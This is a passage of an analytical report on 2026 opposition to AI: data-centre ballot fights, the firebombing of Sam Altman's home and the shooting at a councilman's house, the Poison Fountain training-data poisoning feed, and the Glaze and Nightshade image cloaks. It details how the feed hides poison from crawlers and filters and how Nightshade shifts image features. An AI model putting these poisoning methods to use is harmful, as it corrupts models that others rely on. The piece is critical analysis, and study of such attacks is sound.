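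These victories are weak evidence that the issue decided races, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and many of their candidates would have won whatever they said about data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside the ballot measures and some local races. The evidence was also unclear a year earlier, when Democrats who talked about electricity prices won in Virginia and New Jersey. Fortune (2025) pointed out that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind.

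Precinct results could help show whether data centres won votes for Brown. If they did, he should have done better, compared with other Democrats on the same ballot, in places with a proposed site than in similar places without one. A local measure could also affect turnout by bringing people to the polls who then vote for senator. Until somebody makes these comparisons, I think Transformer's conclusion is more reasonable. In Festus, by contrast, the timing and the campaign leave little doubt about why the incumbents lost.

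The industry tried to influence these elections through super PACs. Those it had funded by April targeted politicians who questioned AI, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Miami Herald. Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and that groups favouring stronger AI safety rules did well. But a group's win-loss record is weak evidence of what its spending achieved. A group can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, and in such a lopsided year the result depended heavily on which party's candidates it had chosen. The industry did clearly fail to make opposing data centres too risky for candidates.

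### The White House and the new Congress

President Trump has tried to answer complaints about bills while keeping construction going. Besides the proclamation on energy costs and the framework his administration issued in March, he secured a promise from the largest AI companies to "pay their own way", which the administration called a "ratepayer protection pledge", Tom's Hardware reported. The pledge is weaker than the terms in Arizona, where the utility can enforce minimum payments through a contract, and it does nothing about noise, land or water.

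The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, was also voluntary. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps respond to fears about what the models might do, but give towns no new power over where the companies build data centres.

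Congress may press technology companies harder after Democrats take control in January. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement, but a national moratorium like the one Sanders wants would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

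## The attacks of April 2026 and the argument over who is to blame

Most opponents of AI have relied on petitions, lawsuits and elections. The two attacks in April 2026, on the homes of OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson, were exceptions. Police arrested a suspect in the Altman case within hours but made no quick arrest in the Gibson case.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

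The main official account of the attack on Sam Altman's home is *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026). It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

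The first part of the document, "Your Last Warning", stated that Moreno-Gama had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. It also said he had acted himself because he had to "lead by example" if he was going to advocate killing. The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that his survival would be a divine sign to "redeem" himself. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

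He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) adds that prosecutors will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California has brought eight more charges (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*), including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house (Hayek, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*, 2026).

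Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. He faces 19 years to life in prison if convicted, according to Newsday (2026). In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said Moreno-Gama had been having an acute mental health crisis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he understood his mission and pursued it diligently.

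The defence's account gained support at a hearing on 8 July, when the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of being prosecuted. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis but that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors would have to show that they had enough evidence for a trial. No trial or verdict appears to have followed by early December, so the prosecution's account remains an allegation.

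Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who had called his San Francisco hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it is a reason not to assume he acted alone.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

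Much less is known about the attack on Ron Gibson. Gibson told Mirror Indy that his eight-year-old son was at home and that the bullets struck a few steps from the table where the boy had played with Lego the day before. Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. The "No Data Centers" note was in a zip-closed bag on the doorstep, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. WFYI (2026) reported that the FBI joined the investigation.

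Police had arrested no one when The New Republic published its article later in April, and no news outlet appears to have reported an arrest since. The note is the only public evidence of motive. It suggests anger about the project in Gibson's district, but doesn't show whether the gunman lived nearby, belonged to a group or cared about AI. Opposition to data centres had been widespread in the county but had not turned violent before, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Gibson continued to support the project after the shooting.

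### What the online reactions show

The New Republic wrote that people on social media "seemed to revel in" the two attacks and mentioned inflamed comments on Instagram, but it gave no figures. Such comments show that some people will publicly applaud an attempted killing, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, one person can comment many times, and platforms tend to promote posts that provoke a response. Some of the comments were probably jokes. A better measure would be a representative survey asking directly whether violence against AI executives is ever justified.

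A few hundred approving comments could still lead someone considering an attack to expect admiration, even if nearly everyone else is appalled. Moreno-Gama had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare and has many admirers online.

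### The groups he had joined

Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of two groups that oppose advanced AI, and both condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes his involvement in detail. He joined the group's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. Moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

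One message, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone about to volunteer for a petition drive could have written the same thing, and it sounds ominous mainly because of what happened later. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The username was harder to overlook than the message, though plenty of peaceful people make the same joke.

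He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that has protested at OpenAI's offices, and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group said yes, and he stopped posting, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

Stop AI had already faced allegations of violence within its leadership. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, and he was still missing in April 2026. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said she had earlier expelled him and his co-founder from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

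PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise said that the group's work gives people "something other than violence to do". These two cases don't show whether they are right. The groups failed to divert Moreno-Gama, but nobody can count the people who might have become violent but went to a demonstration instead.

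### Who is to blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work David Sacks used against AI safety charities, blames people who insist that extinction is imminent. She told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young people even without a call for violence. She pointed to a documentary in which Elmore urges activists to take the threat seriously, but accepted that Elmore never advocates violence in it.

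The suspect's words partly support her. The complaint describes a man who believed that AI was about to end humanity and chose a target that fit this belief. He had also spent time where people discuss that danger. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), an analysis for a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, also finds that many anti-technology extremists share a sense of apocalyptic urgency. A person who expects everyone to die can more easily convince himself that killing one executive is justified.

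But the warnings reached millions of people who did nothing violent, so they can't explain the attack on their own. They may still have raised a very small risk of violence. Researchers could test this only by comparing attackers with similar people who heard the same warnings and stayed peaceful, which is impossible with one suspect. Lubrano thinks Mangione's example also influenced the suspect, and the phrase "Luigi-ing" supports that view. The suspect may have chosen Altman because he feared human extinction, and chosen an attack over a petition because of Mangione's example.

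By blaming only activists, Sacks also ignored the companies' own warnings. A young man who wanted to believe that extinction was near could have got the idea from OpenAI. Even after the attack, Altman treated the fear of AI as justified while rejecting violence, according to eWeek.

The New Republic condemned the violence but linked it to the industry's messages, and warned that more attacks could follow unless companies changed. Its criticism of talk about catastrophe fits Moreno-Gama's case, but its criticism about livelihoods doesn't. The passages from his document quoted in the criminal complaint don't mention wages, electricity bills or data centres, though the complaint only summarises most of what he wrote. The gunman in Indianapolis was evidently aggrieved about a data centre but attacked an elected official rather than the developer, so corporate messaging is at best an indirect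 explanation.

*Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, has a more developed theory of how the industry could provoke violence. AI spreads responsibility for a decision across so many people that someone harmed by it can't tell whom to blame. For instance, an algorithm may deny a benefits claim because of choices that designers made months earlier without knowing the claimant. The anger then turns towards buildings and people that are easy to identify, such as a famous chief executive or a councilman. The article adds that comparable grievances have led to violence in the past when people saw a real harm and believed they had no legitimate way left to stop it.

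The theory helps explain the choice of targets, but neither attack is a good test of it. Moreno-Gama feared a future catastrophe, and no public evidence suggests that an automated decision had hurt him. He could also have acted legitimately through groups he had already found, though he may have thought that hopeless. The article also says that it does not test its ideas against a representative set of cases.

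Ward blames her client's illness more than activists or companies. His parents also said that he had recently begun to have mental health problems and had never harmed anyone. Prosecutors cite evidence of planning: he travelled from Texas, carried a list of addresses and wrote out his reasons. This does not refute Ward's explanation, because a psychotic person can plan carefully while acting on a delusion. A diagnosis would not make his beliefs about AI irrelevant either, since illness might explain why he acted on an idea that others hold peacefully. The court may eventually decide how far his illness reduces his guilt, but its ruling will not establish how much the warnings contributed.

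I think Weiss-Blatt is right that extinction warnings probably shaped this attack, but wrong to conclude that the people who give them are responsible for it. If the danger is real, warning about it is a duty, and a listener's crime does not make the warning false. Critics can fairly ask people who describe an emergency to also say clearly that violence is wrong. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, did so on the day of the attack in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

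### Whether the violence is increasing

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks motivated by hostility to AI. Lubrano writes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists, partly because researchers file many cases under broader headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". The recent incidents he lists involve varied grievances.

| Date | Target | Claimed or suspected attacker | Stated or apparent grievance |
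|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AI data centre under construction in Meudon, France | Anarchist cell | Surveillance and weapons |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network | Fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity |
| 6 April 2026 | Ron Gibson's home | Unknown | A local data centre |
| 7 April 2026 | Technology centre under construction in Pisa, Italy | Anarchist cell | Links between research and war |
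| 7 April 2026 | Electrical sites near Bourges, France | Anarchist cell | Supply of power to arms factories |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Daniel Moreno-Gama (charged) | Human extinction |

The Berlin attack cut off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, a far larger practical effect than either American attack had. Lubrano sees attackers converging on similar targets without a coordinated campaign. This description is reasonable, but a list of attacks compiled after a burst of news coverage can't show whether they are becoming more frequent. The Vulkangruppe alone has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011.

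Jordyn Abrams, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, told The Guardian that AI's role as a driver of political violence is "a very new phenomenon" (quoted in AlterNet). Attacks on people who represent technology are much older. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign that ended in 1996, and eco-extremists in Mexico killed a nanotechnology scientist in 2011. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, concluded that the recent attacks follow an old pattern.

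AlterNet's list of alarming incidents includes an attack on a San Diego mosque by two self-described "ecofascists" who cited "AI slop", or low-quality generated content, among their motives. The attackers chose Muslims as their victims, so the attack is a poor example of a backlash against AI. The gunfire reported near Altman's property two days after the firebombing should also be counted with caution. Police arrested two people, but Nolan wrote that it was unclear whether they had been targeting Altman.

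*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026), a general count of American political violence, attributes seven incidents to personal grievances, or 9% of the total. That implies nearly 80 plots and attacks in 2025. Incidents linked to traditionally left-wing causes rose from two in 2024 to seven in 2025. With numbers this small, a few attacks can make any category appear to surge.

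The growth in peaceful protest is much clearer than any growth in violence. ACLED, an organisation that records protests and political violence worldwide, found a sharp rise in demonstrations over data centres in its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), and noted one case of violence against a public official, in April. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. Lubrano expects more sabotage and possible copycat attacks, and recommends better protection for likely targets. He also warns that if governments treat peaceful critics as extremists, they will strengthen the belief that technology serves surveillance and control, and help the violent minority recruit.

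## How Poison Fountain works and who runs it

The people behind Poison Fountain fear human extinction, as Sam Altman's alleged attacker did, but they attack training data instead of people. Their service produces endless faulty code and text, which other websites pass to crawlers in the hope that AI companies will train on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* dates the release to December 2025. Futurism reported on 12 January 2026 that the project had launched the previous week, which may be when it first looked for publicity.

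### From a crawler's request to a faulty page

A website that takes part in Poison Fountain tries to detect whether each visitor is a person or a crawler. People get the normal page, while crawlers get a document that the site fetches from the project's central feed and presents as its own. The feed generates a new document for each request. Of 2,000 responses that researchers collected for *Anti-AI in the Wild* in August 2026, 98% were unique.

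Site owners can also hide links to the feed in their pages, as Futurism described. A crawler that follows such a link goes to the feed directly, so an AI company could block that one address. Blocking is harder when the documents come from many unrelated websites. Because the documents constantly vary, a company also can't remove them by deleting exact copies of known poison.

On 11 January, atomic128 started a discussion of the project on Hacker News with a post titled *Poison Fountain*. One participant suggested that companies could filter out poison published so openly. Another replied that a second language model was writing the poison, so it differed every time. The project does not appear to have confirmed that it uses a language model for this.

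The poison is easy to change because every site draws it from one feed. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by the site owners. But the sites depend on one operator, and will have no poison to serve if the feed closes. They also have to trust what the operator sends. One Hacker News user warned that a site that passes on another server's responses without checking them could end up hosting material that nobody else wants to host.

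Another weakness is that the scheme relies on recognising crawlers. An AI company can collect pages through an ordinary browser, paying for a subscription if necessary, and compare them with what its crawler received. This costs more than normal crawling, but it would expose the deception. Site owners who depend on search engines also take a risk, because a site that sends nonsense to Google's crawler may disappear from Google's results. The scheme therefore suits a personal website better than a shop or a newspaper.

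### The satellite program

A participant in the January thread posted part of a program from the feed and asked whether anyone could find the errors at a glance. The program calculates the Earth's angular radius, which is half the angle the planet fills in the view from a Starlink internet satellite 552 km above the ground.

The calculation needs one right-angled triangle. Draw a line from the satellite that just touches the edge of the Earth, and another from that point to the Earth's centre. The two lines meet at a right angle. The side opposite the satellite is the Earth's radius, *R*, and the longest side is the distance from the Earth's centre to the satellite, which is the radius plus the altitude, *h*. The angle is therefore

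θ = arcsin(*R* / (*R* + *h*)).

The Earth's mean radius is 6,371 km, but the program gives it as 7,381 km. It also subtracts the altitude instead of adding it. Calculated separately, the two errors have very different effects.

| Version of the program | Fraction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6,371 / 6,923 = 0.920 | 67.0° |
| Wrong radius only | 7,381 / 7,933 = 0.930 | 68.5° |
| Wrong sign only | 6,371 / 5,819 = 1.095 | None |
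| Both errors, as posted | 7,381 / 6,829 = 1.081 | None |

The arcsine of a number is the angle whose sine is that number, and no ordinary angle has a sine greater than 1. The program therefore stops with an error message when it tries to calculate the arcsine of 1.081. The minus sign has in effect put the satellite 552 km underground. The same error would occur for any satellite in low orbit.

These mistakes are easy to miss because the program is valid Python code with sensible names and a neat layout. To spot the wrong radius, a reader has to know the right one or look it up. The note above the calculation gives a clue to the other error, because it adds the altitude while the code subtracts it. But the note also has mistakes. It has a percent sign instead of a division sign, and in Python a percent sign gives the remainder after a division. Its worked example for an altitude of 550 km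 uses two distances only 450 km apart, and it gives the answer as 67.4° when those distances would produce 69.2°.

Anyone who runs the calculation will see the minus sign at once. The wrong radius is harder to notice because, on its own, it changes the answer by only 1.5 degrees. Since 68.5° looks as reasonable as 67.0°, a test would catch the error only if the tester already knew the correct result. An error like this can do more lasting harm than one that crashes the program, because the program keeps working.

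Pretraining can't expose either mistake because it never runs the program. AI companies could run programs before using them as training data, but many files work only alongside other files or with particular inputs. Even the satellite program would load normally and fail only when it had to provide the angle.

The sample also contains a clue to how the feed makes its documents. A comment in the program has "half+angle" where it should obviously have "half-angle". Somebody inventing a deceptive program would have no reason to write that, but software that swaps digits and symbols in existing code might well produce it. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one sample taken in January and the generator has changed often since.

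### What else comes out of the feed

Three researchers checked 322 of the feed's documents by hand for *Anti-AI in the Wild* and found at least one defect in 68% and none in the rest. They looked for false facts, broken logic, references to nonexistent software functions, and misuse of real ones. Of the code documents, 57.9% misused a real function and 56.7% had broken logic. Of the text documents, 62.7% had broken logic and 41.8% contained an invented fact.

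One text is a fluent report of a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros", though the Astros play in Houston. One piece of code has two branches swapped, so when a list of items exists, the program records that there is none. Unlike the satellite program, it could run without an error message and lose the data. Another piece of code refers to "JSONRPCErrorError", a real name with "Error" repeated, and would fail before it started.

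The checkers found nothing wrong with the other 103 documents. They may have missed some subtle errors, or the generator may leave some documents almost unchanged, in which case roughly a third of its output would be usable training data.

The feed focuses on programming. About half its responses are code, and of 50 text documents the researchers sampled, 41 resembled technical documentation and seven news. The programs have a median length of 130 lines, compared with 66 in a large collection of real code. Errors are harder to spot in longer programs, which also take longer to check by hand.

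### The case for damaging AI

On its website, Poison Fountain justifies its purpose by citing a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist often called a godfather of AI and now one of the industry's best-known critics. "We agree with Geoffrey Hinton: machine intelligence is a threat to the human species," it states. It says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and asks visitors to help "the war effort" by storing and passing on the poisoned data.

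Nothing in the coverage suggests that Hinton supports the project, and people can agree with him about the danger without endorsing sabotage. An anonymous member of the project gave the technology news site The Register a separate argument for sabotage, which Futurism repeated. The member said that AI has already spread around the world, so nobody can stop its advance, and "What's left is weapons." SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* likewise presents the project as a response to the limits of regulation.

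The argument is right about models people have already downloaded, since no law could recall every copy. But poisoned data can't affect those copies either. It can only harm models that developers have yet to train, and regulating the most powerful of these is more practical than the member suggested. Training them takes data centres so large that governments can find them, and only a few companies can afford it.

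A better defence, made by one participant in the atomic128 thread, is that sabotage could make AI worse for a while and so give people longer to take "real action" against it. This only works if the damage slows the companies down, and another participant expected them to carry on anyway with less stable and less safe models. A third welcomed that prospect because it would destroy people's trust in what chatbots tell them. Destroying that trust might reduce the use of chatbots, but it is a different goal from preventing extinction, and a model that writes bad code is not necessarily less dangerous.

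The damage might also fall on the wrong developers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August, warned that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The largest companies can spend the most on cleaning their data, so if smaller competitors can't keep up, poisoning could strengthen the firms Poison Fountain most wants to weaken. A Hacker News participant raised this fear, asking whether the project would cement the existing oligopoly.

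Some supporters read a more moderate purpose into the project. One compared it to copy protection, with companies that pay for data getting real data and those that take it getting poison. Another pointed out that the website doesn't read that way. It presents AI itself as the enemy, and the published statement doesn't offer to end the attack in return for any payment or promise. A website owner who only wants to be paid can still use the feed, but would be helping a campaign with a much larger aim.

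### The claim that insiders run it

An anonymous source told The Register that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies and that the situation was "escalating in a way the public is not generally aware of". The claim about their employers made the project more newsworthy, because sabotage by people who build AI would suggest serious alarm inside the industry.

No one has publicly confirmed the claim that insiders are involved. Futurism attributed it to The Register's source and offered no evidence of its own, and SC Media's brief doesn't mention the insiders. The source evidently belonged to the project and had an interest in making it sound important. Real employees would have good reason to stay anonymous, because they could lose their jobs or face legal action, so the lack of names doesn't show that the claim is false, but it does leave outsiders with no way to check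 it.

The feed itself can't show whether the people behind it have inside knowledge. Its code does well against a published set of filters, which might suggest that they do, but anyone can study those filters. The basic idea was public too. SC Media reported that the project drew on published research, apparently the study of 250 documents. A participant in the January thread noticed that Poison Fountain's method is very different, since the feed produces varied errors with no trigger. That could be an expert's deliberate choice or an amateur's misreading of the research.

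Even if the members do work in the AI industry, their motives would still be open to question. When a Hacker News user asked whether poisoning would protect the dominant companies, another sarcastically implied that veteran insiders paid partly in shares would have a reason to want that. There is no evidence of such a scheme. But while a job at an AI company would show that someone was well placed to understand the data, it wouldn't show that their plan was sound or sincere.

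Very few people appear to do the visible work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* refers throughout to a single "developer" who operates the service and announces its updates, but does not identify this person. Others may help without posting, so it is uncertain how many people are involved and who employs them.

### The Reddit community

In February 2026 the developer set up a Reddit forum, r/PoisonFountain, to promote the service and help website owners use it. By mid-June it had 306 threads. The developer had written about 156 of the 291 opening posts whose author is known (53.6%), but only 22.9% of the 3,182 comments.

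*Anti-AI in the Wild* found that 39.5% of the forum's threads contained a claim that the poison works and 16.3% contained scepticism. These figures don't show whether the poison works, because people who think the project is pointless have little reason to join its forum, and the person who starts most of the threads also runs the service.

Scepticism was more common in a separate sample of 45 Reddit threads that mentioned Poison Fountain, drawn from the 25 communities in the study. It appeared in 28.9% of these threads, still far below the 77.4% for threads about Nightshade, a well-known tool for protecting images. Nightshade has been available since January 2024, so people have had more time to test it and argue about the results. People who serve faulty code to a crawler get no feedback showing whether a company used it, so those who believe the method works can easily keep believing it.

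Few people have said publicly that they use the feed. In about 12 of those 45 threads, somebody claimed to have deployed one of the tools discussed. Site owners who want to fool crawlers may prefer to keep quiet, so the real number of users could be much higher. Other programmers have built on the project. One tool released in March relays crawlers' requests to the feed, and another packages poisoned code for upload to GitHub, the largest site for sharing programs.

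The forum is a tiny part of the online opposition to AI. The largest anti-AI community in the study, r/antiai, received 47,035 posts in 15 months, roughly 40 times as many per month as r/PoisonFountain. Only 151 posts, or 4.6% of the actions against AI that the researchers identified on Reddit, involved data poisoning, and 59 of them were on r/PoisonFountain.

### Publicity in April and the terabyte target

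Poison Fountain reached a new audience on 20 April, when the blog post discussed in speckx's Hacker News thread presented it as a hopeful sign of resistance. An early commenter called the blogger "a bit starstruck" by a small group of very interested people. The commenter had no sympathy for anti-AI activism but thought reliable poisoning would be a fascinating computer science problem, and encouraged the activists to continue. Some of the programmers who pay attention to the project are probably also drawn by the technical problem, and they may be just as happy to help defeat the attack.

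The April thread also showed that many of the project's admirers have concerns far from its stated purpose. One participant argued that most opponents of AI don't fear superintelligence and worry more about employers replacing workers with a cheaper, worse system. Another objected that the opposition contains many groups, including people with rational arguments about extinction. A third pointed out that the blogger did not expect AI to destroy humanity. Sharing a tool lets these groups cooperate without settling their differences, as opponents of a data centre do.

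Some later coverage is about other groups with similar names. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that spreads invented news stories. That community is separate from r/PoisonFountain, so its size does not measure support for the feed.

By April, Poison Fountain had set a target of serving one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At four characters per token, that is about 250 billion tokens a day, or a trillion every four days. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so the target is very large even by the standards of training data.

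Serving a terabyte evenly over a day takes a connection of about 93 megabits per second, slower than many home broadband lines. Getting crawlers to request that much is far harder. If an average document is 5,000 characters long, a plausible size for a program of 130 lines, crawlers would have to request 200 million documents every day. Common Crawl recorded 14 pages from the central feed in the first half of 2026. That count excludes anything passed on by cooperating websites or collected by AI companies' own crawlers. The project does not appear to have published a total that would show how close it has come to a terabyte a day.

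## Altered images, crawler traps and false web pages

*Anti-AI in the Wild* identified 3,312 Reddit posts that described an action against AI, and only 4.6% of them involved poisoning data with faulty text, as Poison Fountain does. Image cloaking alters a picture in ways people hardly notice so that a model learns something false from it. In the 21 communities devoted to the dispute over AI, it was about four and a half times as common as data poisoning, with 564 posts.

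The posts are better evidence of interest than of activity, because the study counted any post that proposed, announced, asked about or seriously discussed an action. In anti-AI communities, 59% of the posts about cloaking, poisoning or crawler traps only discussed the tools. Another 31% urged people to use them, and most of the rest explained how.

| Method | What it acts on | Mentions in communities about the AI dispute | Mentions in general AI communities |
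|---|---|---|---|
| Image cloaking | Training of image models | 887 | 66 |
| Detecting AI output | People's use of AI | 81 | 837 |
| Data poisoning | Training of language models | 66 | 4 |
| Blocking crawlers | Collection of data | 58 | 82 |
| Crawler traps | Crawlers' time and bandwidth | 31 | 8 |

The low figure for data poisoning depends partly on how the researchers categorized the tools. They classified Nightshade, the most frequently named tool, as image cloaking, although its purpose is to poison image models. Their sample also left out r/poisonai, a large Reddit community that plants false news for chatbots. Because they searched mainly for the names of tools, they missed most actions that need no tool, such as opting out of training.

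### How Glaze and Nightshade alter a picture

Both leading cloaking tools come from the University of Chicago, where the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng began receiving emails from worried artists in 2022, according to Scientific American. One artist, Karla Ortiz, told Zhao she would love a tool that made image generators produce bananas whenever somebody typed her name (Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*).

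Glaze, released in March 2023, protects an individual artist's style. Someone can try to imitate an artist by further training a copy of an image model on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. Glaze interferes with this if most of those pictures have been altered with it. Nightshade, released in January 2024, is more ambitious and targets the original model that every user shares.

Image models learn from captioned pictures. The simplest way to corrupt what a model learns about dogs is to post pictures of cats captioned as dogs, but Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead developer, told The Markup (2023) that people and software can both easily spot the mismatch. Nightshade instead starts with a real photograph of a dog and an accurate caption, then changes the photograph in three steps.

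First, the program chooses photographs whose captions are clearly about dogs. It then uses a freely available image model to generate "a photo of a cat". Finally, it alters each dog photograph until the model's own software can hardly distinguish it from the cat image.

The last step works because many image models don't learn directly from pixels. A component called a feature extractor first turns each picture into a list of numbers that represent its content, and the model learns to connect the caption with those numbers. The conversion is a long calculation. Thousands of tiny changes to the pixels, all chosen to push the result in one direction, can shift the numbers a long way while a person sees almost no difference. If *x* is the dog photograph, *a* the cat picture and *F* the feature extractor, Nightshade looks for the alteration δ that makes

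distance between *F*(*x* + δ) and *F*(*a*)

as small as possible, while keeping the visible size of δ under a fixed limit. A model that trains on the result receives the word "dog" together with the numbers for a cat. Glaze makes the same sort of alteration, but to disguise an artist's style.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on four image models. With 50 altered pictures, 70% to 80% of the models' images for the targeted word showed the wrong thing. With 200, more than 84% did. With mislabelled pictures of cats and dogs, it took about 1,000 to pass 90%. When the researchers attacked 250 words at once, one model, Stable Diffusion XL, could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

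Such small numbers can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures because few of those pictures concern any one subject. In a commonly used dataset of 600 million, more than 92% of the words the researchers examined each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images. Ordinary pictures of dogs also differ so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while Nightshade's pictures all push it towards the same cat.

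However, these results are easy to overestimate. Three of the four models had already finished their main training, and the researchers mixed the poison into an update of only 100,000 new pictures. The fourth was trained from scratch, but on only a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 related to each targeted word. The attack on that model needed about 45 poisoned images, or 2% of the number of related clean pictures. The larger models had been trained on an average of 986,000 related pictures per word. If the same 2% applied to training one of them from scratch, an attacker would need almost 20,000 altered images. Nightshade is therefore much more promising for protecting something rare, such as the style of a little-known illustrator, than for corrupting a model's images of something common, such as dogs.

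### How researchers removed the protection

When Nightshade came out, its alterations were supposed to survive cropping, compression and smoothing, according to TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available*. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) later examined popular tools meant to prevent style copying, as Glaze is. Simple techniques such as upscaling, in which software redraws a picture at a higher resolution, badly weakened the tools' protection. In a study with human judges, the researchers could bypass every tool they tried. They concluded that such tools give artists "a false sense of security".

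A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) described software that counters Nightshade by detecting a cloaked image, working out the pattern of the alteration from publicly available examples, and subtracting it. The software recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. By then people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times.

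LightShed required specialists to build a dedicated tool, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) showed that ordinary AI image editors can also remove the protection. Given a cloaked picture and a simple written instruction, the editors returned a clean version, and they outperformed attacks designed for particular cloaks. Someone who wants to copy an artist's style now needs little technical skill to get past the protection.

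Glaze's developers had acknowledged this risk. Their website, quoted by The American Genius, says a future algorithm may expose previously safe art, and calls Glaze "not a panacea, but a necessary first step". Nightshade's site likewise says the tool is unlikely to work for long. The main difficulty is that an artist can't improve the cloak on a picture that others have already copied, while a company can keep the picture until somebody invents a way to clean it. The protection also does harm if it persuades artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

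I think Nightshade is defeated less by a company detecting the cloak than by a company removing it. Zhao compared the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge (The Week's *Nightshade*). If a company detects the cloak and throws the picture away, the artist has got what they wanted. If it cleans the picture and trains on it, the tool has failed, but the company will find it harder to say it didn't know the artist objected. The research shows that companies could clean cloaked pictures, but it doesn't show that they do.

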